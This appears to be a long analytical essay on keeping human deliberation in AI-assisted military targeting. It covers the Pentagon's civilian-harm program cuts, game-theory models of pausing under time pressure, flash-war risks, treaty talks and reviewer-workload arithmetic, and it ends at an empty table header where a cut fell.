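Surgical checklists suggest that the effect of a pause depends on how people carry it out. They require the team to stop before the first incision and confirm the patient, the site and the procedure. Haynes and colleagues (2009) reported that deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% after eight hospitals in different countries introduced a checklist. Urbach and colleagues (2014) found a smaller drop across 101 hospitals in Ontario, from 0.71% to 0.65%, which could have been due to chance. The Ontario hospitals may have had less room for improvement, but some teams may also have ticked the boxes without making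 the checks.

Exemptions can make a rule ineffective. Every military needs a faster procedure for troops under fire, but units also use it for attacks that don't qualify. In 2021 Dave Philipps and Eric Schmitt of The New York Times reported that a secret US unit directing air strikes in Syria could avoid the normal vetting by classifying a strike as self-defence. An Air Force officer who had reviewed the unit's strikes told them that by late 2018 it was classifying about 80% of its strikes this way. A partial remedy is to count the exemptions and have someone outside the unit review each one afterwards.

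Failures are hardest to avoid when the pause works as designed and someone dies because of it. Strom and colleagues (2010) tested a computer alert that almost completely blocked doctors from prescribing two dangerously interacting drugs together. Doctors gave up the order after 57% of the alerts, compared with 13.5% under the usual system. But the researchers ended the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment that four patients needed.

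Delay in combat can endanger soldiers who are waiting for support. In September 2009 an ambush pinned down American and Afghan troops near the Afghan village of Ganjgal. They asked repeatedly for artillery and air support, but officers at a distant command post refused or delayed it. Five Americans and several Afghans died. US investigators blamed poor leadership at the command post. But stricter rules to protect civilians had recently taken effect, and many soldiers concluded that caution had killed their comrades. Delay can also harm civilians, for example if a gun keeps shelling a town while a reviewer waits for a second photograph.

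A pause point therefore needs an override that is quick but discourages routine use. An officer could state the immediate danger in one sentence and accept a review the next day. The statement would take seconds during an ambush, but officers would find it awkward to justify overriding eighty pauses out of a hundred.

### What happened to the US civilian-harm review system?

The United States tried to build several of these checks into its military after years of heavy civilian casualties in Iraq and Afghanistan. In August 2022 the Pentagon published its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response plan, with 11 objectives and 133 actions to complete by September 2025. According to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026), the plan called for more thorough preparation before an attack, including real-time maps of where civilians were.

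The plan also provided for independent red teams, which look for other explanations and for mistakes in target identification. Their review would sometimes be a separate step in the targeting process. The Kabul strike lacked this kind of second reviewer. But red teams only advise, so a commander in a hurry could go ahead without their agreement.

The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) reported in May that the military had not fully implemented any of the 11 objectives by the deadline. In February 2025, seven were mostly complete and four were partly complete. That month, the acting head of Pentagon policy and the Secretary of the Army each proposed abolishing or sharply reducing the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which supported the effort. By April 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth had not announced a decision.

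Much of the system stopped anyway. The Army ended funding for red-team instructors and for a database of civilian harm, staff left, and the steering committee did not meet after December 2024. One official told the inspectors that their command did not want to spend money on a program that might soon change. Allam writes that the administration ended the program in 2025, which is a better description of what happened in practice than of the program's formal status.

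The inspectors concluded that the Pentagon "may not comply" with a civilian-harm policy that federal law requires, and recommended a plan to ensure compliance. The Under Secretary for Policy replied that the plan was unnecessary because the Pentagon had appointed the responsible official and the center still had full-time staff. The inspectors rejected this as insufficient because the law also requires the official and the center to perform specific tasks.

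Critics disagree about whether the report was too gentle. According to The Intercept (2026), the center's former chief of harm assessments called it a "whitewash" that played down how thoroughly the program had been gutted. Just Security notes that many of the report's findings match earlier research by the campaign group CIVIC on problems under the previous administration. The report supports part of each view. The committee in charge did not say who was responsible for each action until December 2024, and hiring was slow, so the system was incomplete before anyone tried to dismantle it.

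The senior commanders did not think the civilian protection program slowed fighting. Rose and Allam (2026), in *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed*, report that Hegseth offered them three choices in early 2025. Nine commands chose the mildest, which cut 65% of the staff but kept the program running, and two refused all three. Central Command warned that cuts would make its operations less efficient because it would misidentify more targets.

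The cut to one person still went ahead. Rose and Allam put the original staff at 16, not ten, but the numbers may count different things, such as all positions versus filled ones. The center shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025, according to Truthout's *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, which relays reporting by The Intercept.

Software has taken over some of the work. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reports that the Pentagon developed an AI assistant to speed it up. Truthout adds that military staff use Maven, among other systems, to assess where civilians are. AI could be good at this because it can search maps and public websites for schools far faster than one remaining officer. But if Maven both recommends a target and assesses the civilians around it, an error in its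 data can affect both the recommendation and the assessment, so the assessment would not be a fully independent check.

The number of civilian deaths alone can't show the effect of the cuts. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) gives the official count as 153 in 2025, compared with two in 2024 and one in 2023. The count excludes people killed in strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. But US forces also bombed Yemen far more heavily in 2025 than in 2024, so deaths would probably have risen even with a full staff. A fair comparison would need the number of deaths per strike for similar targets. Current and former officials told Allam that the program would almost certainly have reduced the harm, which is plausible but untested.

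By August 2026, after the Minab strike and the criticism that followed, the Pentagon was considering a partial restoration of the staff, according to Rose and Allam. *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026) reports that in September the Pentagon sent nobody to a meeting at NATO headquarters of an international group on protecting civilians, which the United States had helped to found. The same month, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep control of decisions made with AI, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). Restoring the staff would give commanders more people to ask, but it could slow an attack only if the procedure required somebody to wait for their answer.

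## What does slowing down cost against an enemy who does not?

A commander who waits for a reviewer's answer also gives the enemy time to act. The May 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that a force runs at "augmented human speed" as long as a person decides, however quickly its AI observes and orients, and that an enemy willing to let machines decide would run orders of magnitude faster. Against such an enemy, human review would be both a safeguard and a structural disadvantage.

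The author accepts that human judgment adds value in planning, logistics and intelligence analysis. The argument for removing people applies to fights in which the difference in speed between attack and defence decides the outcome. It starts with cyber defence, where fewer lives are directly at stake. AI can now find a flaw in a defender's software and write a repair, but a person must still approve the repair, and meanwhile the attacker's AI may already be exploiting the flaw.

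This objection also counts against augmentation. Suppose an enemy's machine decides in a tenth of a second. A pilot who checks a target in forty seconds is 400 times slower. If augmentation cut her check to twelve seconds, she would still be 120 times slower, so she would lose a contest of speed alone either way.

But she may only need to meet a deadline. In the earlier example of long-range air combat, an enemy missile takes 40 seconds to arrive. An ordinary check would use all that time, while a 12-second check would leave her 28 seconds to shoot back or turn away. Slowing her own drones would not give her more time, because the enemy's missile would still arrive in 40 seconds.

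The Cipher Brief article also argues that there is little point in using AI if people redo its work, and little point in having the people if they don't. But checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Software might search 10,000 radar tracks for ten suspicious aircraft, and a person could then compare those ten with the civilian air routes. The dilemma is real only when a proper check takes nearly as much work as the original search.

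### Two games about speed

How much a force loses by pausing depends partly on what the enemy does. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, can help model this. Suppose each of two enemies decides in advance whether its machines will pause for human review or run at full speed. The table gives invented payoffs, with side A's first and side B's second. Higher numbers are better.

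| Choices | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| A is fast, B pauses | 4, 1 | 2.5, 1 |
| A pauses, B is fast | 1, 4 | 1, 2.5 |
| Both are fast | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, A does better by being fast whatever B does. If B pauses, A gets 4 instead of 3, and if B is fast, A gets 2 instead of 1. B reasons the same way, so each gets 2, although each would have got 3 if both had paused.

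In the assurance game, a lone fast side still wins more engagements, but its machines also hit wrong targets and cause unwanted escalation. These harms reduce its payoff from 4 to 2.5. A now does best by pausing if B pauses, but still prefers to be fast if B is fast. Mutual pausing and mutual speed are therefore both stable, and which one results depends on whether each side trusts the other to pause.

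We can work out how much trust A needs. Let p be the probability, in A's view, that B will pause:

A's expected payoff from pausing = 3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p

A's expected payoff from speed = 2.5p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 0.5p

Pausing is better for A only if p, the probability that B also pauses, is more than two thirds. If A thinks there is a fifty-fifty chance that B will pause, A will speed up, even though it would prefer both sides to pause.

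A can also make pausing safer without trusting B any more. Suppose better armour or spare aircraft raise the payoff of a slow side facing a fast enemy from 1 to 1.5. Pausing is then A's better choice as long as A thinks B is more likely than not to pause. Spending money on surviving a fast attack can therefore give A more time to deliberate.

Even in the prisoner's dilemma, mutual pausing can last if the two sides meet repeatedly and each would respond to cheating by never pausing again. A side that cheats gains one point now and loses one in every later round. Cheating therefore brings no net gain if the sides expect at least one more round on average. But each side has to notice when the other cheats, and it usually cannot see whether a person approved the other's attack.

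The prisoner's dilemma probably fits long-range air combat, where shooting first can decide who survives. It also fits much of cyber conflict, where mutual restraint is even harder because many attackers are criminals with no interest in an agreement. The assurance game fits nuclear warning better, since a false alarm could destroy both countries and neither gains much by rushing its response when the other does not.

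Neither game fits a planned strike on a building that will still be there tomorrow, because a day's delay matters about as much whether the enemy's machines are fast or slow. The games don't fit a ship's last-ditch missile defence well either. The ship must react quickly even if the enemy's commanders deliberate for hours before launching, and a gun that shoots down missiles does not force the enemy to speed up in return.

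Nobody has measured these payoffs, and leaders may misjudge which game they are playing. If each government keeps announcing that the other is racing ahead, both will lower their estimates of p. In an assurance game, they could then both choose speed even though both wanted to pause.

### Flash wars and trading halts

Speed may be less attractive than it looks. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre warns of a "flash war", in which two sides' automated systems react to each other and escalate before people can intervene. One drone might misread another's manoeuvre as an attack and fire, and the other side's drones would answer within a second. Scharre writes elsewhere that people might still choose whether to start a war but lose the ability to control its escalation or end it when they want.

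His main analogy is the stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share indices fell by 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. According to the regulators' joint investigation, an investment fund had started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold at a pace set by trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed traders' programs bought many of the contracts and began reselling them to one another. This raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster.

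In one fourteen-second period, the high-speed traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Each program was following its instructions. Researchers still dispute how much the fund's program contributed to the crash, but Scharre worries about the feedback between the programs.

The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's automatic safeguard then stopped trading in these contracts for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover. Some individual shares, which traded elsewhere, were still bought and sold at absurd prices, including one cent. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

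Trading halts work because the exchange controls the market. It can stop everyone at once, so nobody loses by stopping alone, and it can undo some of the damage afterwards. Scharre points out that there is no equivalent authority over warring sides. A side that stops alone is exposed to attack, and the damage from a missile strike can't be undone.

The closest substitute is for each side to limit its own machines. If two opposing swarms may each make only ten attacks before a person renews their orders, they can make at most twenty between them without a human decision. Either side can set such a limit without the other's consent, though the one that reaches its limit first may be vulnerable. Leaders can also call each other, as Washington and Moscow have been able to do since setting up a hotline in 1963. But a call takes minutes, and the leaders first have to know that something has gone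 wrong.

The analogy is limited because a trading program can send another order almost instantly and at almost no cost, whereas missiles take time to arrive and drones run out of ammunition. An accidental war between physical weapons would therefore probably develop more slowly than the crash did. Cyber conflict is a closer match. No case of either kind is publicly known, so the argument rests on reasoning about how such systems would interact.

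If the reasoning is right, it changes the games, because the greatest danger arises when both sides are fast. Suppose the assurance game's payoff for mutual speed falls from 2 to 0.5. Pausing is then better whether the enemy pauses (3 against 2.5) or stays fast (1 against 0.5). If being the only fast side is still worth 4, the result is a game of chicken. Each side wants to be fast if the other pauses, and each has a reason to convince the other that it won't pause.

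### What happened in RAND's wargame?

For *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Huh Wong, John Yurchak and colleagues at RAND ran a wargame about a future crisis in East Asia in which the United States, Japan, South Korea, China and North Korea all had advanced autonomous systems. The speed of these systems led to escalation that the players had not intended.

Players also changed how much autonomy their systems had to show resolve, much like throwing the steering wheel out of the window in a game of chicken. The gesture can intimidate only an opponent who sees it, and a software setting is much harder to see than a steering wheel. If it works, it also removes the person who could have called off the attack.

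The RAND researchers concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially of de-escalation. A captain who sees an enemy ship slow down and turn its guns away may realise its crew wants to avoid a fight. Software that only compares the ship with a list of targets would miss this. Crewed forces may also deter an enemy better, because a government that puts its own people at risk shows that it is committed.

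RAND ran a single game with imaginary weapons, so the organizers had to decide how the machines would behave. The game shows that informed people can identify a way for fast machines to lead to unwanted escalation, but not how likely that is. To estimate how much difference speed made, RAND would have had to run the same crisis repeatedly with fast and slow machines, which it did not do.

### What do governments require?

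None of the main official positions on military AI sets a minimum time for deciding about a target. Fakti's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons* summarises US Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last revised in January 2023, as requiring commanders and operators to exercise appropriate human judgment when they use autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. "Appropriate" could mean an hour for a planned strike or a second for a gun that shoots down rockets. The limits on time and area described in the previous section restrict how long a weapon may operate but not how quickly someone may approve its use.

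A revision of the directive is overdue. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update it and ordered a review every year after that. The Pentagon had not released the update by late September, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), citing The Washington Post, and there has been no sign of its release since.

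Nguyen and Horowitz note in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the memorandum also places responsibility for the use of AI within the military chain of command instead of with outside regulators. This settles who answers for a mistake, but the responsible officer may still have had only seconds to decide.

The deadline in the Pentagon's *AI Acceleration Strategy* of January 2026, which aims for an "AI-first" military, is for adopting software. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that the strategy requires the department to adopt the most advanced commercial models within 30 days of release. The strategy also created a board that can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements not set by law. The June memorandum repeated the one-month deadline. It also called for reliable and controllable AI,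 but did not fund this or name an office responsible for it.

Fast adoption is different from fast targeting. A force could install a new model in a month and still give people an hour to consider each target. But operators need time to learn how each model fails. In May the Pentagon increased the number of AI suppliers it allows on its most secret networks from one to eight. If each released two models a year, a new one would arrive about every three weeks. Kane and Chaudhry warn that operators learn to distrust a model, and then bypass it, if nobody has worked out how it fails. By rushing tests, the military could therefore lose some of the speed it wants. The Pentagon has already missed the July deadline for the strategy's first demonstrations.

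Defense Secretary Hegseth went further on 30 September by announcing an Autonomous Warfare Command. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," he said, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. He wants a path to the new command by October 2027. The command is still a concept, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, and the office preparing it deals mainly with investment, buying and testing. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that its leaders set further deadlines two months after Hegseth's announcement. These plans push the military to field autonomous weapons quickly but leave open how much time their operators will have.

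Britain's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, opposes weapons that operate without meaningful and "context-appropriate" human involvement. That involvement can be real-time supervision or limits people set beforehand. An operator could therefore comply without having time to consider each target.

China's apparently stricter position has a large gap. In a 2022 paper for the United Nations talks, it listed five features of unacceptable autonomous weapons: lethality, no human control at any stage, no way to stop them once they start, indiscriminate killing, and learning in ways that exceed human expectations. If only weapons with all five are unacceptable, an off switch is enough to make a weapon acceptable, even when the fighting is too fast for anyone to use the switch. The paper also contains nothing that would slow decision-support software.

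### The treaty talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. At a meeting in September 2026, US and Russian diplomats had several safeguards removed from a draft text. According to Fakti, these included a requirement for a person to check certain targets identified by AI before a strike. This clause came closer to protecting deliberation than anything else in the talks, but it would not have specified how long or careful the check had to be.

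The treaty's review conference in Geneva that November was supposed to decide whether to negotiate binding rules. The month before, 163 states had backed negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). But any one party to the treaty could block an agreement.

In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) reports that at about 2 a.m. on the final night, the draft proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions. By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions or restrictions.

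Løvold of Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, calls the result a setback. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement", though she accepted that people could see the glass as half empty. The facts are compatible with both views. States have two years to develop an instrument, and an expert group will recommend whether it should be binding. But they have not committed to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

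The major powers were divided. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relays The Guardian, lists China among the states that supported a new protocol or were open to one. It lists Britain, France and Germany among those that opposed binding law and preferred a voluntary agreement. But it also says that European and NATO states supported or were open to a protocol, so Britain's exact position is unclear. Diplomats told The Guardian that Russia deliberately obstructed the talks, while the American delegates looked for a compromise.

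In the assurance game, a treaty would help by making each side more confident that the other will pause. It would need a way to check compliance, which is difficult for software. An inspector can count missiles but cannot easily tell whether a program waits for human approval, and the program's owner could change it the next day. States could keep tamper-resistant records of who approved each attack and when, but they would be reluctant to show them to an enemy.

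The states that want binding rules could also negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as other states did to ban cluster munitions in 2008. They would not need Russia's consent, but the treaty would not slow Russia's weapons. Members that paused would be at a disadvantage against an enemy that had not promised to, unless pausing helped them in other ways.

### Can careful oversight be an advantage?

An October 2026 article in War on the Rocks, a website on defence and foreign policy, argues that a military may lose more than it gains if it abandons careful oversight for speed. Its author accepts that Western forces must match their enemies' capabilities and that current review processes cannot keep up with machine speed. But democracies also depend on allies, support at home and influence over international rules, all of which abandoning oversight could weaken.

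British targeting doctrine has a legal adviser consider whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser consider whether it would be wise. A fast process can easily merge the two questions. In the article's example, an enemy commander is in a compound near an important cultural site. The strike would be lawful, but he is secretly discussing a ceasefire, and killing him would almost certainly end the talks. Then he prepares to leave, and nobody knows where he will go. Software might identify him correctly and estimate the damage well, but someone still has to decide whether losing track of him would be worse than ending the talks.

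On this argument, pausing has a higher payoff than the games assign it. In both games, a slow side facing a fast enemy gets 1 and would get 2 by speeding up, so pausing is the better choice only if it is worth more than 2. It might be if holding fire keeps ceasefire talks going. The argument is much weaker in a missile duel, because public support does not help a pilot whose aircraft has been destroyed.

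It is also hard to test. UN investigators judged the strike on the school in Minab to be a war crime, which must have damaged the United States' reputation. But nobody has measured how much allied support the country lost as a result, or whether that loss outweighed what American commanders gained from a fast opening.

"Faster Human Operators or Slower Machines" calculates that a thousand strikes in 24 hours leave about 86 seconds for each decision, though reviewers who shared the work would have longer. The article proposes using AI for oversight as well as for targeting. One system could nominate targets while another acted as a red team and looked for legal, ethical and strategic objections. If the second system flagged 50 of 1,000 targets and people spent ten minutes on each of those, the reviews would take a little over eight hours, compared with 167 hours to review all 1,000 this way.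 This would preserve deliberation for the targets the software identified as most in need of it, without slowing the rest.

The red team would need its own data, since one outdated database could mislead both systems. People might also stop examining the 950 targets the red team did not object to, much as some staff reportedly relied on Maven to flag stale intelligence before the Minab strike.

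## Which decisions suit which strategy?

To fit the work to the people available, a military could have a second AI pick out the 50 targets in 1,000 that people should examine. It could also make its reviewers faster, hire more of them or limit how many targets reach them. A hypothetical workload gives a rough idea of how much each option would help.

### A targeting cell with too much to review

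Suppose software sends a targeting cell λ nominations an hour. An adequate review takes s seconds, and c reviewers share the work. Their load, ρ, is the amount of reviewing that arrives divided by the amount they can do:

ρ = λs / (3600c)

The load has to stay below 1. Above that, the backlog grows until somebody skips checks or lets nominations expire.

If 80 nominations arrive every hour and each needs five minutes of review, a single reviewer faces about 6.7 times as much work as he can do.

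| Change | Load | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7 | He can review 12 of the 80 targets |
| He responds 0.3 seconds faster | 6.7 | He gains less than four seconds an hour |
| His reviews take 20% less time | 5.3 | He can review 15 of the 80 targets |
| Six reviewers | 1.1 | The backlog grows by eight targets an hour |
| Seven reviewers | 0.95 | They can just keep up |
| One reviewer and a cap of 10 an hour | 0.83 | He can keep up, but 70 nominations an hour never reach him |

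Saving the reviewer 0.3 seconds would make no visible difference, though it is more than twice what the simple braking interface saved drivers. No drug or stimulator has reliably made rested people think 20% faster, and even that would leave him too little time for each target. To have five minutes per target, he needs either six colleagues or a cap below 12 nominations an hour.

Faster thinking helps more when a cell already has nearly enough people. If reviews took four minutes instead of five, six people could do the work of seven, with a load of 0.89, provided the shorter reviews caught as many errors.

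A commander can also bring the load below 1 without spending anything, by deciding that 40 seconds is enough for a review. One reviewer then has a load of 0.89 and appears to be coping, but he has far less time to notice a mistake. The people who want more targets should therefore not set the review time, s. It is better to set s by planting errors among the nominations and measuring how long reviewers need to catch them.

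### Why reviewers need spare time

Like the pilot with five drones, a targeting cell needs some idle time to avoid long waits. In the simplest queueing model, where both the arrival of nominations and the length of reviews vary at random, the average time from nomination to the end of the review is:

total time = s / (1 − ρ)

With one reviewer and five-minute reviews, a nomination takes an average of 30 minutes when 10 arrive each hour, and 25 of those minutes are spent waiting. At 6 an hour, the reviewer is busy half the time and the average falls to 10 minutes. He has five minutes for each target in both cases, but at 10 an hour he usually has about four more waiting, which may tempt him to hurry.

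A reviewer who receives 6 targets an hour has nothing to review for half of his shift. Whether this is wasteful depends on the targets. A fixed building will still be there in 30 minutes, so a cell that handles only buildings can keep its reviewers busy nearly all the time. A truck that will drive away in 15 minutes needs a reviewer who is free when it appears.

Reviewers who share a queue need less spare time to keep waits short. If seven reviewers handle the 80 nominations together, a target waits about 13 minutes on average before review starts. With an eighth reviewer, the wait falls to about two minutes. This assumes that any reviewer can take any target, see the evidence behind it and refuse it.

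### When there are only ten seconds

Suppose an operator has ten seconds to decide whether to shoot down an incoming missile. Responding 0.3 seconds faster gives him 3% more time, and thinking 20% faster gains him at most two seconds. A ten-second pause would use up all his time. Colleagues could deal with other missiles, but they cannot give him more time for this one. The extra time may be enough to see the track turn away, but not to call an air-traffic controller.

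Some weapons have to work within seconds. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) reports that in July the US Marine Corps selected Bullfrog, a system that detects and tracks threats such as drones and automatically aims a gun at them. A small drone flying at 100 km/h covers about 280 metres in ten seconds. A system that aims automatically may still need a person to approve the shot, but that person will have very little time to think.

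Neither strategy gives this operator much chance to deliberate. But he and his commander could have thought about the decision that morning, before any missile appeared.

### Deciding before the weapon is switched on

With advance authorisation, people decide where and for how long a weapon may attack, what it may target and what should make it stop. A warship's crew might allow automatic fire for two hours, within 15 kilometres, at anything flying faster than 250 metres a second and lower than 100 metres. An airliner can reach that speed, but not at that height. The crew could also require automatic fire to stop if a friendly aircraft enters the area, and they could spend an hour discussing these limits beforehand.

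Wood (2026) argues that this can be enough for meaningful human control, even if nobody can stop the weapon after launch. He compares it to setting a thermostat to 72°F. The person who sets it controls the room's temperature without watching the heating, and the thermostat doesn't need to understand why they want the room warm. Wood borrows a distinction between the "policy loop", where people set the rules a weapon will follow, and the "firing loop", where the weapon applies them. He thinks people need to be in the policy loop.

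His main example is an anti-tank weapon with radar, acoustic and seismic sensors. It can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers or heavy farm machinery. The person who deploys it can keep it away from farmland and building sites, or use it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out but tanks may be. A short range, a timer that switches the weapon off after an hour, and a requirement that several sensors agree would limit it further. But a bulldozer is also heavy and loud, so all three sensors may mistake it for a tank, and adding a camera would help more than adding another microphone.

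Wood also points out that a rule requiring live human control over every attack would ban missile defences that navies have used for decades. The argument is strong in the ten-second case, where the crew would have to choose between a token approval and no defence.

His conclusion holds only if the person who deploys the weapon knows it well enough to foresee what it will do and is acting in good faith. He also assumes that the weapon does not keep learning in the field, and he says that his argument is not a general case for using such weapons.

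Wood thinks decision-support software can be worse for human agency than an autonomous weapon. People who launch an autonomous weapon have to think the mission through beforehand, because they get no later chance. An analyst reviewing a list of nominated targets sees the machine's answer first and may simply adopt it. The experiments on machine advice support Wood's worry about the analyst. But a commander can also accept a weapon's default settings without much thought. A careful analyst can also still refuse a single target, which nobody can do after launching Wood's weapon.

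### The civilian nobody foresaw

Suppose a farmer is driving his tractor home at night after a breakdown, and the anti-tank weapon attacks it. Wood accepts that this could happen, but he would say the commander still controlled the weapon, much as a soldier controls a grenade he throws into a building that may also have civilians inside. He may be right about control, but the commander had deliberated only about attacking tanks in that area, not about attacking this tractor.

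*Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) gives an example of why advance approval cannot complete the legal duty to verify a target. A commander can establish in advance that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets, but this doesn't establish whether an object a sensor has just detected is a launcher or a lorry. Proportionality cannot be assessed in advance either, because the military advantage and the expected civilian harm depend on what the target is, where it is and who is nearby.

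According to Sari, the ICRC suggests that the operator must finish verifying the target before launch. If Sari is right that this is impossible, the ICRC's position would seem to rule out most weapons that select their own targets. But Sari describes a process in which people settle the legal category beforehand and the weapon matches what it detects to that category.

How well this division works depends on the weapon. The Israeli-made Harpy flies to an assigned area, searches for radar signals and compares them with a library of enemy air-defence radars. If it finds a match, it dives on the radar, and if the radar stops transmitting, it aborts the attack. The signal it detects is also what makes the radar a target, so there are few ways for it to misidentify one.

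Sari contrasts this with a weapon modelled on the SPICE-250, a guided bomb that recognises targets from camera images. In normal use, a person assigns each bomb a target, but Sari imagines a version that searches for several kinds of target itself and ranks what it finds. It would rely on learned visual features, which are only proxies for what makes something a lawful target, so it might mistake a truck carrying pipes for a rocket launcher. Even the Harpy does not detect whether civilians are near the radar.

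Wood answers part of the objection in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025). The law does not forbid every attack that may harm civilians, and courts judge commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time. In a war between regular armies, identifying a tank is largely a matter of recognising an object. Wood contrasts this with conflicts where fighters look like civilians.

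According to a policy paper from the German Institute for Global and Area Studies (GIGA, 2026), autonomous weapons used in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan cannot reliably distinguish civilians from combatants in complex urban areas. This claim and Wood's could both be right, since Wood's best examples involve armoured vehicles and few civilians.

Advance authorisation therefore works best when the facts are unlikely to change between the decision and the attack. Suppose a commander has checked that an area is empty, and that civilian vehicles enter it at random, once every ten hours on average. The chance of one arriving during a ten-minute mission is under 2%. For a one-hour mission it is about 10%, and for a ten-hour mission 63%. The commander may have deliberated just as carefully in each case, but after ten hours her judgment is probably out of date.

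If people can supervise the weapon, they can correct for some of this. Puscas notes that an interface lets operators intervene when events on the ground undermine the assumptions behind the plan. A ship's crew may not have time to intervene in a single shot, but they can switch off automatic fire between attacks.

Deciding in advance also allows mistakes that affect every later engagement, such as the overly broad criteria for identifying missiles in the Patriot that shot down the Tornado. But people could have tested those criteria against the flight paths of friendly aircraft before the war, when they had far more than a minute.

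### Should machines do the fast work and people the slow work?

Another proposal, developed in a 2026 series from the US National Defense University, is to divide the work according to how quickly someone has to do it. Murray, Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 1*, examine attempts to influence how people think, where beliefs and online conversations keep changing while a headquarters decides what to do. By the time staff have approved a reply to one rumour, a different one may be spreading. If they deliberately slow down, they may miss the chance to act at all.

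*Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 2* proposes that AI should observe, orient and act at machine speed, within limits that people set and adjust, while a person still makes the decision. Letting machines decide too would keep pace with events, but the paper treats the resulting loss of accountability for the use of force as unacceptable.

Murray and colleagues support this with reasoning and diagrams but report no experiment or measurements. Targeting also differs from influence campaigns in that a headquarters can correct a bad message but cannot undo a strike.

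In the workload model, if faster machines double the nominations from 80 to 160 an hour and people still make every decision, one reviewer's load rises from 6.7 to 13.3. Reviews may also take longer, because the reviewer no longer learns about the situation by doing the orienting himself. Dividing the work this way protects deliberation only if it limits what reaches reviewers or adds more of them.

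Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini raise a similar concern from law and ethics in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*. They argue that time pressure, the limits of human thinking and opaque software can leave people with only a marginal role in decisions that are formally theirs. Assigning a decision to a person in an organisation chart would not prevent this.

Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, offer a more detailed scheme with five levels of autonomy. At the lowest level, software makes recommendations that people must interpret and check. In the middle, it carries out limited tasks, with compulsory reviews and fixed points where people can intervene. At the highest level, it adapts and directs itself, and people exercise control through testing and doctrine before deployment. Commanders would adjust the level to the mission, increasing human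 involvement when the risk is high and autonomy when time is short.

This advice is sensible for an urgent decision with little at stake, or a serious one with plenty of time. It is less helpful when a decision is both urgent and dangerous, such as judging whether an aircraft approaching a warship is an attacker or an airliner. The scheme also calls for human checkpoints when a situation is about to escalate, which may be when there is least time for them.

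Annett and Giordano themselves identify another drawback, which is that as autonomy increases, authority moves from the person at the console to those who design and authorise the system, and it becomes harder to say who is responsible. This is also a problem for Wood's argument. If an engineer chose the anti-tank weapon's sensors, a general chose the area and a captain chose the hour, each may have assumed that one of the others had considered the risk to tractors.

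Older research outside the military debate provides better evidence on how to divide the work. Linda Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined the results of 18 experiments on automation. More automation generally improved routine performance, but people coped worse when it failed. This harm was most likely when automation selected what to do as well as analysing information. The finding supports using software to gather and analyse information while people choose the action. But few of the tasks resembled targeting, and a commander can't use the finding to work out how much time the person needs.

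### Matching the remedy to the decision

DiNapoli argues that the loop terms suit simple, linear systems better than complex ones. The pilot with five drones, for example, may face several kinds of decision on one flight, and a single rule for the whole flight would be too slow for some or too hasty for others. If an enemy fighter has launched a missile at her, she needs a clear display, good training and limits she set for her drones before take-off. If the drones have found a parked truck, she can tell them to wait while someone at headquarters looks at it.

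Most of the differences in the table below come from how much time is available and how much harm a mistake would do. Who sets the deadline and whether anyone can reverse the mistake also matter. A defender can usually reverse an automatic software repair that causes an outage, and can therefore authorise a whole class of repairs in advance. A nuclear launch is irreversible, so a short deadline for that decision is a reason to find more time.

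Decisions about planned strikes are the easiest to improve because the attacker usually sets the pace, and British military doctrine already requires staff to keep reviewing target lists as new information arrives. A recent photograph and a few hours to review the target would help those staff much more than a stimulant or a brain interface.

No experiment has compared all these remedies on the same task, so the table is a judgment based on separate evidence for each.

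| Decision | Time available | Harm if wrong | What helps most | What helps little |
|---|---|---|---|---|
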